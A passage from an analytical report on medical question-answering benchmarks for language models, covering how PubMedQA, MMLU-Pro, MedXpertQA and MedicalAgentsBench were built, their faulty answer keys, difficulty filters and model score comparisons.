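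Jin, Dhingra and colleagues also built a much larger artificial set for training, which people sometimes confuse with the smaller one. A program took titles that were statements, put "is", "are", "do" or "does" in front, and inferred yes or no from whether the title contained a negation. Warner and colleagues print four faulty PubMedQA questions, including "Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center?", which the physician noted is not a question. All four have this machine-made form, so they probably come from the artificial set. They provide little evidence about the 500 test questions, whose wording came from the researchers who wrote the articles.

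### How the 78% human score came about

The human score on PubMedQA is a by-product of the labelling. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues compared the final labels with those of the annotator who had not seen the abstracts' conclusions, and 78.0% matched. That annotator did the same task as a model, so the figure is much easier to interpret than MedMCQA's 90%. But it is the score of one doctoral candidate reading abstracts from every branch of medicine. Its sampling margin is 2.6 points if it covers all 1,000 labelled questions, and larger if it covers fewer.

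The annotator took part in the discussions that settled the disputed labels, which may have moved some of those labels toward the annotator's first answer. But the other annotator had read the conclusion and probably won most of the arguments, which would have moved labels the other way.

Even the annotator who had read the researchers' conclusions matched the final labels only 90.4% of the time.

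A score of 81.6% is slightly above the human figure of 78%. Nananukul and Kejriwal call the advantage marginal, since 78% lies at the lower end of their best model's interval. Always answering "yes", which requires no skill, gets 55.2%, 26 points below the best model.

### A plateau since 2022

The best model in the 2019 PubMedQA paper scored 68.1%. The best systems reached 78.2% by 2022, and scores have hardly risen since. GPT-4 scored 81.2% in 2023 and Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 81.6% in 2026, a difference of two correct answers out of 500. GPT-5.4, which leads clearly on MedMCQA and scores 96.4% on MedQA, gets 77.6% on PubMedQA, slightly less than Codex did four years earlier.

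Most changes that raise scores on the other two sets do not raise them here. The table's reasoning row averages results from the six open models that Molavi and colleagues ran in both modes, and the other rows use scores from Nananukul and Kejriwal. All figures are in percentage points.

| Difference in accuracy | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2026 model minus GPT-4 in 2023 | 8.6 | 10.1 | 0.4 |
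| Larger minus smaller model from the same developer, average of six pairs | 8.8 | 10.8 | 1.3 |
| Best 2026 model minus Llama 3.1 8B | 27.2 | 25.4 | 3.8 |
| Reasoning mode on minus off, average of six open models | 7.0 | 3.8 | −0.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B came last of fourteen models on both MedQA and MedMCQA, but on PubMedQA it scored 77.8%, level with DeepSeek V4 Flash and ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro (76.0%). Even smaller models came close in tests by Molavi and colleagues. Qwen2.5-3B, with 3 billion parameters, scored 69.1%, and a 1.2-billion-parameter model that they trained on worked solutions to other medical questions scored 70.8%. Warner and colleagues found that letting OpenAI's GPT-OSS models reason for longer raised scores on almost every benchmark in their collection, but PubMedQA was one of the two exceptions.

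PubMedQA can still distinguish between models. Qwen 3.7 Plus answered 34 more questions correctly than MedGemma 4B. The twelve main models were either all right or all wrong on every question except 172. Under McNemar's test, a 34-question lead is significant even if exactly one of the two models was right on each of those 172.

But these differences do not match differences in ability. The three Qwen models score between 80.6% and 81.6%, although the smallest trails the largest by almost ten points on MedMCQA. The two MedGemma models, which Google tuned for medicine, score lower, at 74.8% and 77.4%. The differences seem to reflect tendencies shared by a developer's models, such as how readily they answer "maybe", more than knowledge of medicine.

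Model rankings also change from study to study. GPT-OSS 120B beat GPT-OSS 20B in tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal (78.4% to 75.0%) but lost to it in tests by Molavi and colleagues (74.5% to 77.9%). The second study used a different prompt and scored open models on only 466 of the 500 questions, leaving out those whose Swedish translation had unresolved problems. On MedQA, the larger model led by at least five points in both studies.

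### Why scores stop below 100%

Three things could explain a plateau like this. Models may lack a skill the questions require. The answer keys may have enough errors that correct answers are often marked wrong. Or, on PubMedQA, the line between "maybe" and the other options may be unclear, so two careful readers of the same abstract choose different answers.

Larger models, newer training and reasoning all raise scores on MedMCQA, as one would expect if weaker models lacked a skill. When the six larger models in the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal voted on each question, the majority scored 85.3%, against 83.8% for the best single model. The gain is within the sampling margin, but it is consistent with different models missing different facts. Missing knowledge is therefore the most likely reason for a good part of the remaining errors. Damaged text and wrong answer keys cause some of the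 others, but nobody has measured how many.

None of these things helps on PubMedQA, where the six-model vote scored 80.8%, below the best single model. The task may depend on a skill that does not improve with size or reasoning, but that would be strange, since language models have become much better at reading a short text and saying what it shows. Medical vocabulary is not the obstacle either. When Molavi and colleagues switched the questions from English to Swedish, six open models with reasoning off lost 8.8 points on MedQA and nothing on PubMedQA.

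A sign of a noisy answer key is that strong models agree with one another and disagree with the key. One such case in PubMedQA is a title that asks whether the Barthel index, a score of how well a patient manages everyday activities, is by itself an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". The annotators may have made a mistake. Or the results in the abstract may point to "no" while the conclusion, which the models never saw, says "yes". In that case the key matches the conclusion, but a model cannot reach it from the text it gets. Such disagreements may also help explain why models score below chance on the PubMedQA questions that survive difficulty filtering.

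The published estimate of about 1% wrong labels would make noise a minor matter, but it may well be too low.

The "maybe" explanation is the best supported. Another title asks whether counting small follicles in the ovary predicts the outcome of IVF better than the patient's age and hormone level do. The key is "maybe", but all twelve models answered "yes". A finding that holds with some qualification could be labelled "yes" or "maybe", and the annotation rule does not specify how much qualification separates the two. The annotator who had read the conclusions and still missed 9.6% of the final labels must have faced the same ambiguity.

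"Maybe" is the correct answer to 55 of the 500 test questions, so a model that never gave that answer could score at most 89%. If it also got 8% of the yes and no questions wrong, it would score 82%, almost exactly what the best models score. But a model that got half of the "maybe" questions right and 14% of the others wrong would get the same score, so the total score isn't enough to tell which case applies.

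Researchers could tabulate each model's existing answers against the keys. If most errors involved "maybe", the boundary between "maybe" and the other answers would be the most likely cause. They could then add the annotators' two-part rule for "maybe" to the prompt. A jump in scores would mean that models had been reading the abstracts correctly but applying a different definition of "maybe".

The stronger test needs doctors. Several of them would label the 500 questions independently, first without the conclusion and then with it, in the same two-step way that Saab and colleagues used for MedQA. There are four results to look for:

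- If the doctors agree with one another and with the key before they see the conclusion, the models lack a skill.
- If they agree with one another but not with the key, even after reading the conclusion, the key is wrong.
- If they come round to the key only after reading the conclusion, the abstract without it does not contain the answer.
- If they keep disagreeing with one another, mostly over "maybe", the category has no firm boundary.

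The existing human scores give some support to the last two explanations. One reader matched 78% of the labels without seeing the conclusions, and another matched 90% with them. This suggests that the missing conclusion lowers scores by several points and the choice of word lowers them by several more. Because only one person filled each role, part of the gap may reflect differences between the two readers.

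### Are the two sets saturated?

Nananukul and Kejriwal say that only MedQA, of the three sets, is saturated. The best model is still below the expert score of 90% on MedMCQA. On PubMedQA it is only just above the expert score of 78% and has barely improved on GPT-4's 2023 result. However, Warner and colleagues call an older collection that contains all three sets, MultiMedQA, mostly saturated. They say it consists mainly of recall questions that the strongest models have largely mastered.

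Neither verdict fits both sets. Nananukul and Kejriwal are right about MedMCQA, though the distance to 90% is weak support because of where the 90% figure comes from. Better evidence is that the set still separates strong models and its scores are still rising. MedMCQA mostly tests recall, but a model that misses one question in seven has not mastered it.

On PubMedQA, they observe that the best score has barely risen in three years and take this as a sign that the set is not saturated, but their results don't clearly support that conclusion. A flat score could mean that models are stuck well below the highest attainable score, or that models have reached it and it is far below 100%. Nobody has established what the highest attainable score is. If it is around 85%, PubMedQA is saturated in the full sense, but if it is 95%, models are failing at something that none of the usual improvements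 addresses.

The distinction makes little practical difference when comparing two models. A two-point gain on PubMedQA amounts to ten more correct answers. When Molavi and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of GPT-OSS 120B, it answered 26 more questions correctly.

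## MMLU-Pro and MedXpertQA: two sets filtered for difficulty when they were made

MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA include easy questions along with hard ones. Two other teams used models to find easy questions and dropped them before releasing MMLU-Pro and MedXpertQA. MedXpertQA is a newer set of questions from medical licensing and specialist exams. At first, models scored far lower on these two sets than on the three older ones.

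### Building MMLU-Pro

Wang and colleagues started with 13,937 MMLU questions and merged the 57 subjects into 14. They gave every question to eight small models: four versions of Meta's Llama 2 (with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each with and without chat training), two versions of Yi-6B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They dropped a question as too easy if more than four models answered it correctly.

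The eight models belong to only four families, and related models tend to answer the same questions correctly. If all four Llama 2 models answered a question correctly, one more correct model was enough to remove it. Lucky guesses removed very few questions, because eight models guessing independently among four options would produce five or more correct answers less than 3% of the time.

The rule removed 5,886 questions, or 42% of the total. It removed 60% of business questions, 44% of health questions and only 16% of mathematics questions. The team then added problems from a website of worked science and engineering exercises and from two existing collections, TheoremQA and SciBench. These make up 43% of the finished benchmark's 12,032 questions, but none are in the health part. According to Shao and colleagues, the health part's 818 questions come from eight MMLU subjects: clinical knowledge,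 professional medicine, college medicine, medical genetics, anatomy, nutrition, human ageing and virology.

After GPT-4-Turbo had written the extra wrong options, the team reviewed the questions in two phases. In the first, experts checked the answers and discarded questions that needed a picture, lacked information or did not suit a multiple-choice format. In the second, Gemini 1.5 Pro checked all the options and flagged any marked wrong that might be right, and human experts decided each case. Among the questions from MMLU, the reviewers found 350 wrong answer keys, 385 bad questions and 1,953 cases of a correct option listed as wrong.

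It is hard to write six more convincing wrong answers for a question that already has three, so 17% of MMLU-Pro questions ended up with fewer than ten options. The average across all questions is 9.47 options, so those 17% must average about seven, which means reviewers removed an average of roughly three from each. Some health questions have only three options left.

### What each change does to a score

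Dropping easy questions lowers scores by changing which questions remain, while adding options lowers them by reducing the chance of a correct guess and giving a model more wrong answers to choose from. Shao and colleagues' results help to separate the two effects. In early 2025 they tested ten models on MMLU-Pro's 818 health questions and on 1,089 ordinary four-option MMLU questions from six medical and biological subjects.

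| Model | MMLU, medical subjects | MMLU-Pro, health | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.3% | 79.7% | 15.6 |
| o3-mini | 93.5% | 69.7% | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 68.6% | 22.3 |
| o1-mini | 91.1% | 67.4% | 23.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 87.2% | 65.5% | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.5% | 65.1% | 24.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 63.7% | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.6% | 61.6% | 24.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.7% | 57.6% | 22.1 |
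| GPT-4o-mini | 84.3% | 57.1% | 27.2 |

GPT-4o scored 90.9% on the MMLU questions. If it scored the same on the 1,562 health questions that Wang and colleagues started with, it would make 142 errors. If it also got all 681 dropped questions right, those errors would all be among the remaining 881, where it would score 83.9%. On these assumptions, the filter lowers its score by seven points. The drop would be smaller if GPT-4o missed some of the dropped questions.

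The lower chance level with ten options has a smaller effect. If GPT-4o either answers correctly without guessing or picks at random, a score of 83.9% with four options means that it answers 78.5% of the questions without guessing. With ten options it would get one in ten of the rest right and score 80.7%, about three points lower.

GPT-4o actually scored 68.6%, 12 points lower than that. The same calculation leaves 7 to 17 points unexplained for eight of the other nine models, and none for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

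Partial knowledge probably explains much of the remainder. A model that can rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two is right half the time. If three of the six new options also look plausible to it, it guesses among five and is right one time in five. The two sets of questions also cover different subjects: only the MMLU-Pro column includes nutrition, human ageing and virology, and many of MMLU's virology questions are faulty. A cleaner test would give models the same 818 questions with their original four options.

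Wang and colleagues also argue that MMLU-Pro demands more reasoning than MMLU. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before answering, it gained 1.5 points on MMLU and 19.1 on MMLU-Pro. This is good evidence for the benchmark as a whole but weaker evidence for the health part, which has none of the added science and engineering problems that often need several steps of calculation.

### Scores since 2024

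The harder questions spread the models' scores further apart. Wang and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo grew from about 2 points on MMLU to 9 on MMLU-Pro. Prompt wording also mattered less. Across 24 reasonable prompts, a model's score typically varied by 4 to 5 points on MMLU and by about 2 on MMLU-Pro.

In Shao and colleagues' tests, health scores range from 57.1% to 79.7%, a spread of 22.6 points, compared with 15.6 on the MMLU questions. DeepSeek-R1 leads by ten points, far more than sampling error could produce. Memorization may have helped it, since it was one of the open models that showed signs of having memorized MMLU and MMLU-Pro questions. But QwQ-32B and Llama 3.3 70B showed similar signs and finished in the middle and near the bottom, so exposure to the questions does not produce a high score by itself.

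The best score on the full MMLU-Pro benchmark in mid-2024 was GPT-4o's 72.6%. By 2026, leading models had clustered between 83% and 90%, according to DemandSphere, a software vendor that tracks AI benchmarks. This is a rough figure from a secondary source, and the same page elsewhere gives the range as 60–90%. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own model comparisons, lists MMLU-Pro among its "legacy" evaluations in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, a description of its testing methods.

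### Faulty questions in MMLU and MMLU-Pro

Scores between 83% and 90% leave little room for improvement if many answer keys are wrong. The health questions in MMLU-Pro all come from MMLU, whose errors are well documented. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Ong and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. For each question, an expert judged whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether that option matched the key. Where possible, they also traced the question to its source.

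They found faults in more than 9% of the sample. The sample gives small subjects as much weight as large ones, and the team's estimate for MMLU as a whole is lower, at 6.49%.

Virology was by far the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions out of 100. About 30 had the wrong answer marked as correct, often on simple questions such as how to describe a pandemic. Gema and colleagues suspect that errors arose when someone converted the source textbook into a dataset. In one faulty question, the proposed way to prevent Ebola outbreaks is to send US troops to West Africa. Human ageing, another health subject, had faults in more than 10% of its questions.

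These faults changed how models ranked. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on the virology questions and ranked 16th, but on the sound questions in the sample it scored 93% and tied for first. In a few other subjects, models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. Gema and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the models had memorized the questions.

MMLU-Pro should be cleaner than MMLU because experts reviewed it, but the review may have missed some errors. A filter that drops questions when models' answers match the key tends to keep questions whose key is wrong. The review then removed 63 of the 881 remaining health questions (7%), hardly more than the number of faulty questions in the virology sample alone. The filter may have already removed some of those faulty virology questions, and the reviewers may have corrected the keys of others without dropping them.

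Estimates of how many errors remain in MMLU-Pro differ widely. Wang and colleagues had experts examine 120 questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and the experts attributed 2% of these misses to a wrong answer key. GPT-4o missed 27.4% of the benchmark, so this is about 0.5% of all questions. The estimate rests on only two or three cases, and it is probably too low because it leaves out questions where GPT-4o matched a wrong key.

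0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* gives a much higher figure second-hand. It summarizes an independent audit of MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MMMU-Pro, which found that up to 12% of questions had formatting errors, wrong answer keys or several right answers, and that top models scored about 98% on the cleaned versions. The summary gives no separate figure for MMLU-Pro, and "up to" suggests that 12% is the rate for the worst of the three.

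If 12% of MMLU-Pro's answer keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 88%, and the leading models of 2026 would have almost no room to improve. If only 0.5% were wrong, a model scoring 90% would still be missing almost one in ten of the correctly keyed questions. Counting the wrong keys in the health questions would show which case is closer for medicine.

### How MedXpertQA chose its questions

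MMLU-Pro measured difficulty only by what small models could answer. *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025) also used the results of people who had answered the questions. It collected 37,543 questions from two US licensing exams, 17 specialist board exams and several sources of questions with images. The specialist exams test doctors at a higher level than the licensing exam behind MedQA. The questions that needed no image, about 26,700 of them, became the part of the benchmark called MedXpertQA Text.

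| Stage | Text questions left | All questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 26,675 | 37,543 |
| Filter by human results | 5,013 | 10,146 |
| Filter by models | 2,612 | 4,737 |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 2,578 | 4,683 |
| Review by physicians | 2,455 | 4,460 |

The human filter did most of the cutting. For each question, the team looked at what share of examinees had chosen each option and computed a Brier score, which measures how far those shares are from the ideal of everyone choosing the right answer:

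B = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Here N is the number of options, yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and ŷᵢ is the share of examinees who chose option i. Suppose 85% of examinees choose the right option and 5% choose each of the three wrong ones. The score is (0.15² + 3 × 0.05²)/4, or 0.0075, so the question is easy. If 30% choose the right option, 60% choose one wrong option and 5% choose each of the other two, the score is 0.21.

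Unlike the share of correct answers, the Brier score also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If the same 30% of answers were right but the other 70% were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the score would fall to 0.16. A question with one very tempting wrong answer therefore counts as harder than one on which people guess. The cut-off also depended on how difficult medical experts had rated the question. About 17% of the questions lacked this information and skipped the human filter.

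In the model filter, five models answered each text question. Three were small open models that tried every question four times, and the team dropped any question that one of them answered correctly all four times. A model guessing at random among five options would do this less than 0.2% of the time, so the rule mostly removed questions that a small model could answer without guessing. The other two models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest then available. The team kept the questions that all the models answered incorrectly.

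MedXpertQA's filter was much tougher than MMLU-Pro's. The largest models in MMLU-Pro's filter had only 13 billion parameters, and a question could stay even if four of the eight models answered it correctly. But the MedXpertQA team used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help choose the questions and later tested both models on them, which put those two at a disadvantage.

### Rewriting and review

The questions came from public sources, so models might have seen them in training. To reduce that risk, Zuo and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rephrase each question without changing its content. The same two models replaced wrong options that few examinees had chosen and brought the number of options to ten for text questions and five for questions with images.

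The team checked the effect of the rewriting by comparing GPT-4o's explanations with the published explanations for the same questions. Overlap was already low and fell only slightly, from 0.189 to 0.166 on one measure and from 0.269 to 0.242 on another. Rephrasing also does little against a model that has learned the medical point of a question, because the point stays the same.

Licensed physicians then reviewed every question. In the text part they recorded 528 problems, about one for every five questions. Of these, 399 were options that did not fit the question, 73 were inconsistencies in the information given, and the rest were mainly formatting and wording problems. The reviewers corrected most of the flagged questions and deleted 123.

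As in MMLU-Pro, the most common fault was in the options, and some faults remained. One example text question in Zuo and colleagues' paper describes a man whose neck became stiff on a long flight and asks for the primary movement of the lower neck vertebrae. The ten options include both "sidebending", which osteopathic textbooks give as the answer, and "lateral flexion", which is another name for the same movement. A model could therefore be marked wrong for a correct answer.

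The list of problems has no category for wrong answer keys. The physicians' review guidelines included checking for factual errors, but the paper does not estimate how many keys are wrong. Exam boards check their questions carefully, so the original keys are probably more reliable than MMLU's. The keys can still go out of date, and rewriting a question can change which option is best.

### MedXpertQA's scores

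The table gives the accuracy that Zuo and colleagues measured on MedXpertQA Text in early 2025. They used GPT-4o to label each question as either needing complex reasoning or mainly testing knowledge. Human reviewers checked a sample of these labels and found about 4% of them wrong.

| Test-taker | All text questions | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 44.7% | 46.2% | 39.7% |
| Examinees before licensing | 42.6% | 41.7% | 45.4% |
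| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| o3-mini | 37.3% | 37.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 30.4% | 30.6% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.3% | 19.9% | 25.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.1% | 14.0% | 18.3% |

Models score much lower here than on the older sets. OpenAI's o1 gets 44.7%, while o1-preview, an earlier version, scored 96% on MedQA. Qwen2.5-32B is not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

To save money, Zuo and colleagues tested o1 and o3-mini on only a tenth of the questions, about 245, so o1's score has a margin of error of 6.2 points either way. Shao and colleagues later ran o3-mini on all 2,450 test questions and got about 33.5%, almost four points below its score on the small sample. DeepSeek-R1, which both teams tested on the full set, scored about the same in both studies.

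o1 scored slightly higher than the examinees, who were senior medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams, but the two numbers are not comparable. The examinees answered the original questions, with fewer options and thus better odds for a guess. Zuo and colleagues argue that the changes would hardly affect human accuracy, but they did not test this. On the other hand, the team had picked questions on which examinees did badly, which pushes the human score down. The 42.6% is low largely by design, and it says little about what trainees know in general.

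MedXpertQA was still hard in 2026. Warner and colleagues found it the hardest of the 19 automatically scored benchmarks in their collection and called it "largely unsolved". Their 61 models averaged 23.6% on it, against 78.4% on MedQA. Large open models averaged about 29% and the smallest about 15%. These averages include many small or older models, so they reflect typical performance more than the best performance.

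A result from Molavi and colleagues allows an estimate of how a stronger model, GPT-5.4 (March 2026), scored on MedXpertQA. GPT-5.4 averaged 81.3% over ten medical sets, weighted by size. MedXpertQA accounts for 2,209 of the 9,733 questions, and GPT-5.4's scores on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA are known. To reach its average, it would have needed about 40% on MedXpertQA if it had answered every question in the other five sets correctly, or about 60% if it had done only as well on those five as the best models of early 2025.

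GPT-5.4 is almost certainly better than the models of early 2025 but not perfect, so its MedXpertQA score should lie between their scores and 100%, perhaps around 50%. That would be a modest gain over o1's 44.7% after more than a year, and it might be no real gain, given the margin of error on o1's score.

### How long a filtered set stays hard

MMLU-Pro stopped being hard for the best models much sooner. GPT-4o already scored 72.6% in the paper that introduced the benchmark. In early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.7% on the health part, and within about two years of the benchmark's release the leading models had similar scores near the top of the scale. The filter had removed only questions that small models could answer, and later models soon surpassed those small models.

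The difference between the filters is clear in small models' scores. After Molavi and colleagues trained their 1.2-billion-parameter model on worked solutions, it scored 65.0% on MMLU's medical and biological questions, 36.5% on the health part of MMLU-Pro and 15.0% on the reasoning part of MedXpertQA. The MedXpertQA score was only 3.8 points higher than before training.

MedXpertQA has stayed difficult longer than MMLU-Pro, probably because it drew on specialist exams and its filter used some of the strongest models of 2024 along with the results of human examinees. Comparing only two sets can't show how much each of these contributed. Some of the difficulty may also come from faulty questions, which better medical knowledge would not help a model answer.

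## MedicalAgentsBench: a hard subset drawn from existing benchmarks

MedicalAgentsBench consists of 862 questions from eight published sets, and at least six of ten language models got each question wrong. Some of the questions have been filtered for difficulty twice, because they come from sets such as MMLU-Pro and MedXpertQA that had already been filtered.

Tang, Shao and colleagues posted the first version of *MedAgentsBench* in March 2025. The 2026 revision lists Shao as first author, changes the name and reports three runs of each experiment instead of one.

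### What the benchmark was for

MedicalAgentsBench was built to compare two ways of getting a language model to reason more about a medical question. One is to use a reasoning model such as o3-mini or DeepSeek-R1. The other is to add steps around an ordinary model. In a multi-agent method, for instance, copies of the model play different specialists, discuss the case and settle on an answer.

The full sets were poorly suited to this comparison. GPT-4o answered 88% of MedQA correctly without help, which left about 150 questions on which any method could improve its score. Earlier studies of agent methods had also picked their own samples of around 300 questions, which made their results hard to compare and meant a researcher could choose a sample that favored a new method. Tang and colleagues fixed one set of questions and one set of prompts, and they recorded the cost and time of each answer.

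MedicalAgentsBench consists of ordinary multiple-choice questions that a single model or a group of agents can answer. Its name has caused some confusion. For example, the survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a test of collaboration between agents.

### How the team chose the questions

MedicalAgentsBench used ten models to filter questions: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B. All ten answered every question in the source sets. A question became a candidate if fewer than half of the models chose the recorded answer.

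The team then took up to 100 candidates from each source, counting the reasoning and knowledge parts of MedXpertQA as separate sources. MMLU supplied only 73 questions and MedBullets only 89, probably because neither had more candidates.

| Source | Test questions | In the hard subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 100 | 8% |
| MedMCQA | 2,816 | 100 | 4% |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 100 | 20% |
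| MMLU-Pro, health | 818 | 100 | 12% |
| MMLU, medicine and biology | 1,089 | 73 | 7% |
| MedBullets | 308 | 89 | 29% |
| MedExQA (five allied health professions) | 935 | 100 | 11% |
| MedXpertQA, reasoning | 1,861 | 100 | 5% |
| MedXpertQA, knowledge | 589 | 100 | 17% |
| Total | 10,189 | 862 | 8% |

The released files hold 894 questions, 32 more than the benchmark's own total of 862, so later papers give two different totals. Molavi and colleagues list the extra 32 as coming from AfriMedQA, a set of African medical exam questions.

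Because each source has a quota, PubMedQA's 500 questions count about as much toward the average score as MedMCQA's 2,816. The quotas also mean that the standard for "hard" differs greatly between sources. Most models got the selected MedQA questions wrong even though they usually do well on MedQA, while most models fail most MedXpertQA questions.

Tang and colleagues write that they prioritized questions that need several steps of reasoning. Their evidence that the chosen questions need such reasoning is that models do badly on them.

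### The memorisation check

MedicalAgentsBench tested whether models had seen the questions in training by having them complete the second half of a question from the first, without seeing the answer options. The method, called MELD, comes from earlier work on GPT-4. A program counts how many single-character changes would turn the model's continuation into the real second half, then converts the count into a percentage of matching characters. Unrelated English passages also match in places by chance, so a score of about 20% probably means the model has not memorized any of the question.

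OpenAI's models had median similarity scores of 20–25% across the medical sets. DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.3 70B had higher scores, with medians of 25–30% on MedExQA and some questions above 80%. Similarity reached 60–90% on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and open models reproduced more than 95% of a question's characters on some benchmarks that the paper does not name. A manual check of MedMCQA and MedExQA suggested that some of the overlap there came from standard medical phrases that any trained model would produce.

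The team chose GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as the main models for its later tests of agent methods because they showed the least sign of memorisation.

Scores on the hard subset were between 20% and 40%, lower than on the source sets. Tang and colleagues conclude that their filter picks questions that test reasoning rather than memory. If several models have memorised a question and its answer, most of them get it right and the filter drops it, so the subset probably has a smaller share of memorised questions than the full sets. But it doesn't follow that the remaining questions test reasoning, because a question can also be hard when its answer key is wrong.

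### What the medical students checked

Four medical students reviewed the questions and removed 21 of them. Shao and colleagues print an example of each of the main faults:

- **Wrong key.** A MedExQA question asks which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The key was the ninth, but the fifth nerve controls the chewing muscles.
- **Missing information.** A MedQA question about a man with a scaly rash contains the words "image shown", but the dataset has no image.
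- **Not medical.** An MMLU-Pro question asks how satisfaction changes over a long marriage.

The students also rated how many steps of reasoning a question needs, from 1 (direct recall) to 5 or more. They did this for 180 questions, and the team measured their agreement with Fleiss' κ:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of rater pairs that gave the same rating, and Pₑ is the share expected if the raters gave the same mix of ratings at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The overall κ was 0.62. If the students had used all five levels equally often, Pₑ would be 20%, and this κ would mean that about 70% of pairs agreed.

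Agreement (κ) varied widely between sources, from 0.73 on MedQA and 0.72 on MedMCQA to 0.42 on the knowledge part of MedXpertQA and 0.11 on MedBullets. The low MedBullets figure may not mean that raters often disagreed, because κ also falls close to zero when they put almost every question at the same level, which makes chance agreement very high. If the team spread the 180 questions evenly across sources, each figure is based on only about twenty questions.

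A κ of 0.62 is respectable and shows that the students used the scale in much the same way, but it doesn't show that their step counts explain why models fail. Three of the five printed examples also have problems, which gives some reason for caution.

One example, from MedMCQA, asks for the minimum number of lobes needed to form a tooth. The keyed answer is one, but dental anatomy textbooks give four, which was also an option. Another question describes an elderly man with heart failure and asks how his medication works, "as depicted with the dashed line" in a graph that the dataset lacks. All four students rated this question 4, although they removed the rash question for the same kind of fault.

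The third question concerns a man who delivers packages and has a high fever, chest pain and a widened shadow near the heart on his X-ray. It asks for a feature of the organism responsible, and the correct answer is a capsule made of D-glutamate. That capsule belongs to the anthrax bacterium, which fits the packages and the X-ray. The reasoning printed with the question diagnoses pneumococcal pneumonia, and reaches the answer by wrongly giving the pneumococcus a D-glutamate capsule. All four students counted three steps, though they may have been counting the correct reasoning rather than the printed one.

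### Scores on the full sets and the hard subset

The table shows the accuracy Shao and colleagues report for three of the ten models on the four sets, next to the chance level.

| Set | Chance | GPT-4o, full | GPT-4o, hard | o3-mini, full | o3-mini, hard | DeepSeek-R1, full | DeepSeek-R1, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 25% | 88.2% | 32.2% | 93.0% | 52.9% | 91.8% | 47.1% |
| MedMCQA | 25% | 76.3% | 25.2% | 77.5% | 24.1% | 82.2% | 30.9% |
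| PubMedQA | 33% | 79.3% | 8.8% | 79.3% | 16.0% | 75.7% | 12.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, health | about 10% | 68.6% | 20.8% | 69.7% | 15.0% | 79.7% | 36.8% |

GPT-4o scores 56 points lower on the hard subset of MedQA than on the full benchmark, and 70 points lower on that of PubMedQA. Some of this drop follows from the selection rule alone, because the questions were selected based on the mistakes of the same ten models that were then tested on them.

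The hard subset widens the gap between models. On the full MedQA test, o3-mini leads GPT-4o by 4.8 points, and on the hard questions it leads by 20.7. The full test still gives stronger evidence that o3-mini is the better model, even though it includes many easy questions. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the 4.8-point gap on 1,273 questions is about 4.2 standard errors wide, while the 20.7-point gap on 100 questions is about 3.0.

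Other differences between models are too small to rank them on 100 questions. o3-mini leads DeepSeek-R1 by about six questions on hard MedQA. On MMLU-Pro, o3-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-4o on the full set and lower on the hard subset, and neither gap exceeds the sampling error.

The strangest results are on PubMedQA, where all ten models score between 8.8% and 16.2% on the hard questions, below the 33% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o's chance-corrected accuracy is −0.37, where 0 means random guessing.

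Calculating from the full and hard scores, GPT-4o got about 97% of the other 400 PubMedQA questions right, and the ten models averaged about 93% on them. The 100 hard questions account for roughly three quarters of the ten models' errors on PubMedQA. On these hard questions, the models agree on an answer that differs from the recorded one, whereas models that didn't know the answers would guess and be right about a third of the time.

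Selecting questions that models missed pushes scores below chance to some extent in any set. But on MedMCQA the same procedure left GPT-4o and o3-mini at about chance, so PubMedQA has some additional problem. The most likely cause is the unclear boundary between "maybe" and the other two answers.

### Agents against a plain instruction to think

Shao and colleagues tested nine methods on the hard subset. The simplest, chain-of-thought prompting, only asks the model to write out its reasoning. In Self-Refine the model criticises and revises its own answer, and in MultiPersona it plays several characters who compare answers. MDAgents uses a team of simulated clinicians, with more or fewer members depending on how difficult the case seems. AFlow searches automatically for a good sequence of steps.

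The table gives the average accuracy over the nine parts of the subset, rounded to whole percentage points. The two reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, were not run with AFlow or with SPO, a method that optimises the prompt automatically.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 11% | 18% | 25% | 28% |
| Chain of thought | 20% | 26% | 28% | 33% |
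| MDAgents | 17% | 24% | 26% | 35% |
| Best method for that model | 21% (Self-Refine) | 30% (AFlow) | 29% (MultiPersona) | 35% (MDAgents) |

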